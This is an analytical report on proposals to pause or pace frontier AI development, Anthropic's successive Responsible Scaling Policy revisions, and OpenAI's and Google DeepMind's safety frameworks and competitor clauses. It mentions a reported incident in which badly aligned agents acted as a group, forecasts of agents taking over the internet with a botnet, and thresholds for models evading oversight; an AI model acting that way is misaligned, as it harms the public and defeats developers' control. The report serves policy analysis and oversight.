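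size of the first run after the pause ÷ size of the last run before it = 4^(length of the pause in years)

The first training run after a six-month pause would be twice as large as the last run before the pause, a smaller increase than that between many successive models. After a five-year pause, it would be about a thousand times as large. Neither run would be larger than it would have been without a pause, but developers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

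The overhang argument is therefore weak against the 2023 letter and stronger against a long pause that leaves chip production alone. Companies would presumably buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, though they would still need many to run existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept part of the objection, conceding that because their plan leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Building it might take a decade or more if governments destroyed the chips and the factories' capacity to replace them. They chose to keep the chips as a political compromise and rely on monitoring to offset the risk.

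### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei said that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to impose any restraints on it, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June Anthropic's research arm argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, according to *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026).

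The Hugging Face incident followed in July. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman calls it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and says it forced OpenAI to pause its training. He then said developers might have to pace AI so society had time to prepare. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down to be ready in case it became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

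Amodei went further in his September essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

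He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

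Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would keep building larger models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. The proposal contains no compute cap and, because work would never stop, no condition for resuming it.

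Amodei became more specific in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) recommended legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing in general. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the speed limit would include short pauses. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If each generation took four months and depended on the one before, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months.

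In early December, Anthropic's CEO moved closer to the campaigners. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China. He put the chances at "very low" but thought "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his calling a pause undesirable a few weeks earlier, unless he had meant only one that authoritarian states would ignore. PauseAI has long held that companies and countries will not pause for long unless others do the same, so on this point he and PauseAI now differ mainly about how likely an agreement is.

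New evidence explains the timing of Amodei's change well. His objection to the 2023 letter was that models were too weak to teach researchers much or do serious harm, and both of his new reasons directly address that objection. People with different interests also changed position after the same incident, including Altman, whose company it embarrassed, and laboratory staff who benefit from fast progress. AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly supported the call by 13 September.

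Commercial interest may have shaped the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should police itself. The 2023 signatories had made a similar complaint about unelected technology leaders. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would mainly benefit the leading company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, adds that Amodei did not mention that the EU already required much of what he described, such as adversarial testing and incident reports. But those duties do not limit how fast companies may advance.

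Others objected that he asked for too little or too much. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of caution, and that the example is still badly inadequate. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition now, not after "another warning shot". David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The White House had responded to the September debate with a voluntary accord, whose terms *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

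### What could count as evidence

If governments paused AI development and no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the pause, and opponents would reply that there had never been any danger. If nobody paused and no catastrophe followed, supporters could say that the dangerous models had not arrived yet. Both sides could argue this way honestly, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

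Warning signs can still shift the odds. In an invented example, suppose that if AI is on course to escape human control, there is a 30 per cent chance each year of a serious incident in which systems evade their developers. If it is not, the chance is 5 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees three quiet years should lower the probability of danger from 50 to about 29 per cent:

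0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.95³) ≈ 0.29

An incident in the fourth year should raise the probability that the danger is real to about 71 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed 30 per cent chance of an incident in the early years. If the danger comes only from models far stronger than today's, that chance might have been 6 per cent, and we would learn almost nothing from three quiet years. People who expected harm from the models of 2024 should have updated when none came, while those who feared only superintelligence had little reason to.

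The case for a pause would be stronger if more capable models evaded controls more often despite greater safety efforts, if evaluators missed serious faults that came to light after release, or if AI sped up the development of new models more than it sped up safety research. It would be weaker if safety methods developed on one generation kept working on much stronger ones, or if incidents became rarer and milder as models became more capable. A single incident like the one at Hugging Face fits the first pattern but cannot establish a trend.

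Amodei's botnet forecast is unusually specific because it gives a range of 6 to 12 months, which puts the deadline between March and September 2027. But he wrote that a group of agents "could be capable" of such an attack, so the forecast could be right even if no attack happens. To test it, evaluators would have to check whether agents could carry out the attack on an isolated network.

Opponents' claims are no easier to test while nobody pauses. Governments could learn about enforcement from a trial in which one team tries to hide a training run in a monitored data centre and another tries to find it. Short pauses would also show whether developers use the time well. OpenAI's interruption in July could provide such evidence if the company publishes what it learned.

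Campaigners could also make their conditions for lifting restrictions more precise. In *Pause World*, Elmore, who supports a pause, lists among her open questions how to draw the line on a principled basis and how to test when dangerous abilities will emerge. Similarly, the 2025 statement does not define how much agreement makes a "broad scientific consensus". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. If the organisers named the share at which they would lift the prohibition, repeating that survey could show how far opinion was from that threshold.

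## Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind

Most campaigners wanted the whole industry to pause together, but in September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic logged each revision in public, and Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the final rewrite, published a long account of what he thought was wrong with the old policy.

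### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which loosely follow the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms:

- ASL-1: models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program
- ASL-2: models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be useful, including Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time
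- ASL-3: models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help
- ASL-4 and above: levels that Anthropic left undefined, promising to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, caused directly by a model. Each level required Anthropic to have measures against theft of the weights before training such a model, and measures against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay new models if its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to protect them.

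Anthropic planned to test for the next level each time a model's effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of a warning at one test, then grow fourfold to about two thirds of the dangerous amount before the next, which left some room for error.

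Anthropic promised to pause training if a test indicated danger before the next safeguards were ready, and then to work out whether the danger was real. If it decided that it had designed the test too cautiously, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards were in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

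Under an escape clause in the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first consult governments and make as much of its case public as it could. The company also explained in a footnote that it would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, since a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. So in 2023 Anthropic had considered and rejected the argument that its models added little to the risk from competitors' models.

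The board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes every revision. The table lists the changes that matter most for the promise to pause.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
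|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, promise to pause, emergency clause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI research ability, longer gaps between tests, no fixed safety margin, wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, research threshold split in two, no promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
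| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause alone, new public risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold, statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trustees may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again, fewer staff see fully unredacted reports |

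Anthropic's October 2024 revisions drew on a year's experience. The company reported several small breaches of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests, and not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold margin. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, because teams had been rushing, and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to measure it. Both changes responded to evidence about how the procedure worked. But since Anthropic could not measure its safety margin, it could also have concluded that it needed a larger one.

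Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, which was stricter than waiting for it to fail a test. But it changed the escape clause in a way that helped the company keep up with competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new clauses. The new one no longer required a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

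The May 2025 revision is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to be able to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards.

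Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a general method of bypassing the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it when it rewrote the standard in October 2024. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that stopping such people would have been unrealistic in the time available. The approaching release probably forced the company to settle the question, and it chose the interpretation it could meet.

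### A trial that could not keep up

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was safe without them. Further research did not settle whether the danger was real. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and explains that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. It could not argue convincingly that the risk was high either, because those tests could not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

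To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which Karnofsky (2026) describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. This design best separates the effect of a model's help from people's own skill. In February 2026, more than nine months after the safeguards took effect, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence of high risk. Anthropic called the trial's results ambiguous and added that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

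The delay in getting trial results matters more when they are reassuring than when they are alarming. If a trial shows that a 2025 model helps novices make a weapon, a stronger 2026 model very probably does too, but if the trial shows that the 2025 model doesn't help, the stronger one still might. A company that relies on slow trials to prove its models safe will therefore always lack that proof for its newest models.

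### How a promise to stop can distort a finding

Karnofsky had helped METR, the evaluation group, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for what became version 3.0 the next month. In his account, the old promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. The mechanism has five steps:

1. Staff generally understood that a model past either of two later thresholds would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. One threshold concerned help for state weapons programmes, the other a dramatic acceleration of AI research.
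2. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross these thresholds within two years.
3. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.
4. He also thought that pausing alone would achieve little, because competitors would carry on and ambiguous evidence would not persuade governments to act.
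5. Anyone who declared that a model had crossed a threshold would thus do the company great damage for little visible benefit.

He wrote that the result was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He had felt this pressure himself, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

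Several reasonable decisions can together produce a wrong outcome. Suppose evaluators multiply five estimates to get a model's score, and each estimate is 10 per cent too low because someone gave the company the benefit of the doubt. The score would then be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of what it should be. A model that is 60 per cent above the threshold would appear to be about 6 per cent below it.

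Karnofsky's testimony has its own bias, since he uses the pressure he describes to argue for removing the pause. Still, few employees publish something so awkward about their employer's safety assessments, and two of Anthropic's decisions suggest how cost may have affected those assessments.

Anthropic treated uncertainty about its models as a reason for caution in 2025 but not in 2026. In May 2025 it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, and applied them. It later described their cost as reasonable. In February 2026 it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of its two research thresholds. It decided that the model could not, while conceding that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

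The comparison is weaker than it looks because crossing the lower research threshold would not have forced a halt. Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. The company had little to gain by denying that the model had crossed the threshold. The strongest pressure Karnofsky describes concerned higher thresholds, which nobody thought Opus 4.6 had reached.

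In March, the outside reviewer METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence in the sabotage report clearly. But in a separate review in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's wider February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section drew on a survey about the use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

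### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the judgement on Opus 4.6. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors, which included keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what the company thought the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations included protecting weights against capable states and the general demand for a strong argument that a model would not make catastrophe more likely.

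In place of the pause, Anthropic said it would publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its most capable internal models as well as those on sale. It would also publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade its own progress toward them. It replaced the two research thresholds with a single threshold close to the higher one, so it no longer had to answer the question that Opus 4.6 had made difficult.

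Some conditional promises to delay remained. They apply to "highly capable" models, which means models that cross the new research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
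| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The old promise would have disadvantaged Anthropic most in that situation, which the company wrote had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, which any company can do.

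### The people who had relied on the promise

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Readers on the forum LessWrong thought this too mild. One commenter, who helps run the site, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy was binding and told the commenter to hold the company to its thresholds. The commenter also said that employees had dismissed or insulted people who predicted Anthropic would change the rules when they became inconvenient. The commenter considered version 3.0 a broken promise, though not one made by Karnofsky, whose own statements had been consistent.

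Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments the critic had quoted, replied that he had only been describing what the policy said at the time, and that the policy had clearly stated when the company would pause. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger is right about the text, which always included a procedure for amending it. But the critic has the better argument about whether outsiders could rely on the promise to pause as a guide to what Anthropic would do, which was its main use to them.

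The critic also said the policy had done practical harm, because some people working on AI safety had believed Anthropic's promise to protect its weights even from the Chinese government and had planned around it. The critic, who had some amateur background in computer security, had told Anthropic employees that this was unachievable and that the company would drop the requirement before it had to meet it. Another participant, familiar with work on securing AI models, had never heard anyone cite the policy as a reason for that work, so it is unclear how many people it misled.

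The broadest complaint was about if-then commitments in general. The critic argued that since 2023 the field had put most of its money and talent into tests that would trigger later action, instead of asking governments to slow development directly. In the critic's view, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous and the companies had not kept their promises to act. A commenter who had taken the other side in 2023 conceded that the critic's position had held up better.

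In response to Amodei's proposal to slow down, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic sets a badly inadequate example of caution. His complaint also applies to Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top" in which companies competed on safety, but competitors can copy the withdrawal as easily as the promise.

Williams and Freund had the same worry about competitors, and thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They wanted more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals. Their first reaction was negative, but they later came to view the change more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. They had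 doubted that the company would ever pause, so they thought less was lost by dropping the promise. They also valued the risk reports, though these still depend largely on Anthropic assessing itself.

Their preference for honesty is reasonable if the promise was already empty, but Karnofsky's account suggests that it was not. He credits the old policy with making the company build much better defences against jailbreaks, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He thinks this happened because the public goal was difficult but achievable. He concedes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the threat of a halt, but is fairly optimistic that more specific and realistic goals will make up for it, though nobody had tested this when Anthropic removed the threat.

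### Learning or competition

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0: ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

In 2023 Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce findings that would persuade other companies and governments, but the biological research showed that the results might be too ambiguous to do so. This new evidence is a good reason to publish fuller risk reports, but it does little to justify dropping the pause. If a company cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, it can also require more proof of safety before continuing, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

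Karnofsky writes that even when he supported the goal of protecting model weights from states, he thought it was unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. He expected companies to start work and "figure something out" if regulation did not come. He was surprised that people treated the policy as a hard promise and resisted changes to it.

The political argument for the revision reflects some learning from events. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards by the time models became very capable. Karnofsky points out that the policy appeared when prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. But he says this realisation was not recent and did not prompt the revision, which he attributes mainly to flaws in the policy's design. In its announcement, Anthropic gives the political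 climate more weight. Karnofsky says people give different accounts of what changed because they understood the policy's original purpose differently, and he considers both accounts honest. Williams and Freund add that if only governments can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it does.

Competition best explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The policy's introduction attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one paused while others went on. In the 2023 footnote, Anthropic had taken the opposite view, that competitors' dangerous models did not excuse its own. The company cited no finding that this view was wrong. It had changed its mind about how much one developer's restraint would achieve, at a time when restraint was about to become expensive.

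There is no sign that a particular rival product or lost contract caused the change. Karnofsky had argued for it for a year and wanted it made long before a threshold forced the decision, because a last-minute retreat would have set a worse example. But he also writes that Anthropic should balance safety against business needs and would not be competitive otherwise. Anthropic therefore made many of the additions in version 3.0 because of what it had learned, but most of the removals because of competition, which it expected more than it had experienced.

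### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

Nine months later, the company announced a finding of the kind that had once threatened to stop it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw without significant help from AI
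- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling
- the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A lab moving at double that rate would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator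 implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it said those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

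METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, resulted from eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR found that an index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous nineteen months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

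If the baseline is the policy's ninefold gain in a year, progress at 1.4 times the normal rate would mean a gain of about 22-fold in a year, and progress at 1.9 times would mean about 65-fold. Both are below the 81-fold gain that counts as double the normal rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

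Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and new capabilities. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

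Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had said only that it "may imminently" do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count acceleration that it expects.

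Under version 2.2, the higher research threshold had much the same definition, and crossing it would have required the safeguards that Karnofsky thought impossible to build in time. Anthropic would have had to pause, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy in a hurry. Under version 3.4, crossing it mainly activates plans to improve security and monitoring. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and redacts important information, an outside reviewer must also see the full version. But Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed the threshold, so even that requirement might not apply until a later model.

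### Whether the declaration supports Karnofsky

If the threat of a halt had discouraged Anthropic from concluding that it had crossed a threshold, it should have become more willing to reach that conclusion once the threat was gone. As Karnofsky's account would predict, Anthropic then declared a very demanding threshold met based on a forecast, before any one model had clearly crossed it.

Other explanations also fit the company's conclusion. AI was contributing far more to research in November than in February, so an honest evaluator might have reached the same conclusion under either policy. The company also had reasons to disclose the finding in its filing. Securities law penalises firms that hide important risks from investors, and a denial would have been hard to defend because METR had just published an estimate close to two. Investors may also see rapidly improving research as a strength,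 and the finding supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold. In version 3.1 it specified that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity, which is easier to double. In version 3.4 it excluded cases in which AI merely kept progress steady while other factors slowed it. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, so they cannot explain why the company declared it met. But they do mean that the November decision and the judgement on Opus 4.6 applied different definitions and cannot be compared directly.

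The August report is the evidence hardest to reconcile with Karnofsky's expectation that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer had drastic consequences. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause almost six months earlier, yet it still gave the public a firmer denial than its private analysis supported. Perhaps it was only rounding a figure that it believed was too high. If not, some other pressure remained after the promise was dropped, such as commercial secrecy or reluctance to cause alarm.

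A single declaration is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. To test them, Anthropic could give two groups of evaluators the same evidence about a model near a threshold, tell only one group that a positive finding would halt development, and compare their answers. Over several years, METR could also check whether the public versions of Anthropic's risk reports consistently understate the risks described in the private versions, and whether the gap widens when more depends on the answer.

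## Safety commitments at other AI companies, and their exit clauses

Eight months after Anthropic first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, 15 other companies joined it in a similar pledge at the AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their safety frameworks. If a rival has released a comparable model without safeguards, both frameworks now allow the company to weaken its own.

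### The Seoul pledge

The 16 original signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to build or release any model whose risks no safeguard could bring under those limits.

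Each company sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model's remaining risk is below them. It can base a threshold on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the circumstances of release. This seems to let a company count only the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already create. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", so a company can rewrite its thresholds without breaking the pledge as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons.

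The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such policies, ten of them original signatories. The other two, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, joined later.

| Original signatories | What they had published by the Paris summit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Frameworks that predated Seoul, which Anthropic and Google had since revised |
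| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | First frameworks |
| xAI | A draft |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Nothing that METR counts |

No signatory appears to have withdrawn from the Seoul pledge or cited it as a reason for abandoning a model. Anthropic's February 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the pledge. Williams and Freund point out that the policy would let Anthropic publish a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still justifies release. The pledge rules out such a release unless the company also redefines what it considers intolerable. Anthropic explained its revision publicly, as agreed in Seoul, but the revision gave up much of the pledge's purpose.

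### Which risks the frameworks cover

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document". The framework rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a highly capable model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or below.

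OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels. A model with "High" capability now needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

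Google DeepMind's framework dates from 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul pledge, and the company has revised it three times. The table lists the main changes to the risks each company covers.

| Revision | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Added AI that deliberately undermines human control, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; removed autonomy as a separate category | The first version had named the added risks as candidates |
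| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removed persuasion | Does not meet the definition of severe harm and needs solutions across society |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list | Nobody can study them fully without classified information |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Kept self-improvement from the old autonomy category and moved the rest to the research list | Self-improvement is a distinct danger that may be irreversible, while the other risks are not yet well enough understood |
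| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation | Could cause harm on a large scale, though research is at an early stage |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Added lower thresholds for weapons and for models that can evade oversight | To deal with significant risks before they become severe |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. OpenAI did not cite evidence that models were less persuasive than it had feared, and Google DeepMind called its manipulation threshold exploratory. The two companies seem to have disagreed more about what a framework for catastrophes should cover than about what models could do.

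### How Google DeepMind's promise to stop disappeared

In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. In the second, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its response "may involve putting" deployment or development on hold. The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), has no such sentence.

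The company still has to judge the risk acceptable before it releases a dangerous model, but it no longer describes stopping as the expected response when safeguards are late. It made this change in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. The change attracted much less attention than Anthropic's did.

Google DeepMind also made a small change in the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), where it promises only to review the framework. In the 2025 version, it promised to update the framework at least once a year.

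### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that OpenAI's precautions achieve less when attackers can use the other model. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already done so. The clause could lead to that, but its conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's.

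| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival's model has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Another public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards |
| What the company must show | Rigorous confirmation of the facts, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's | That the added risk is acceptable, with rivals' models as one factor among several |
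| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function" |
| What it must make public | The adjustment, and information supporting the claim that its safeguards are stronger | Nothing specific to this decision |

Google DeepMind's clause on releasing models covers misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not models that could automate AI research. A separate provision on protecting model weights covers both risks. The company may accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, that security matches what others apply to similar models.

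Outsiders also know less about who makes these decisions than they did in 2025, when the framework named three internal councils. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, criticizes the new governance section for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

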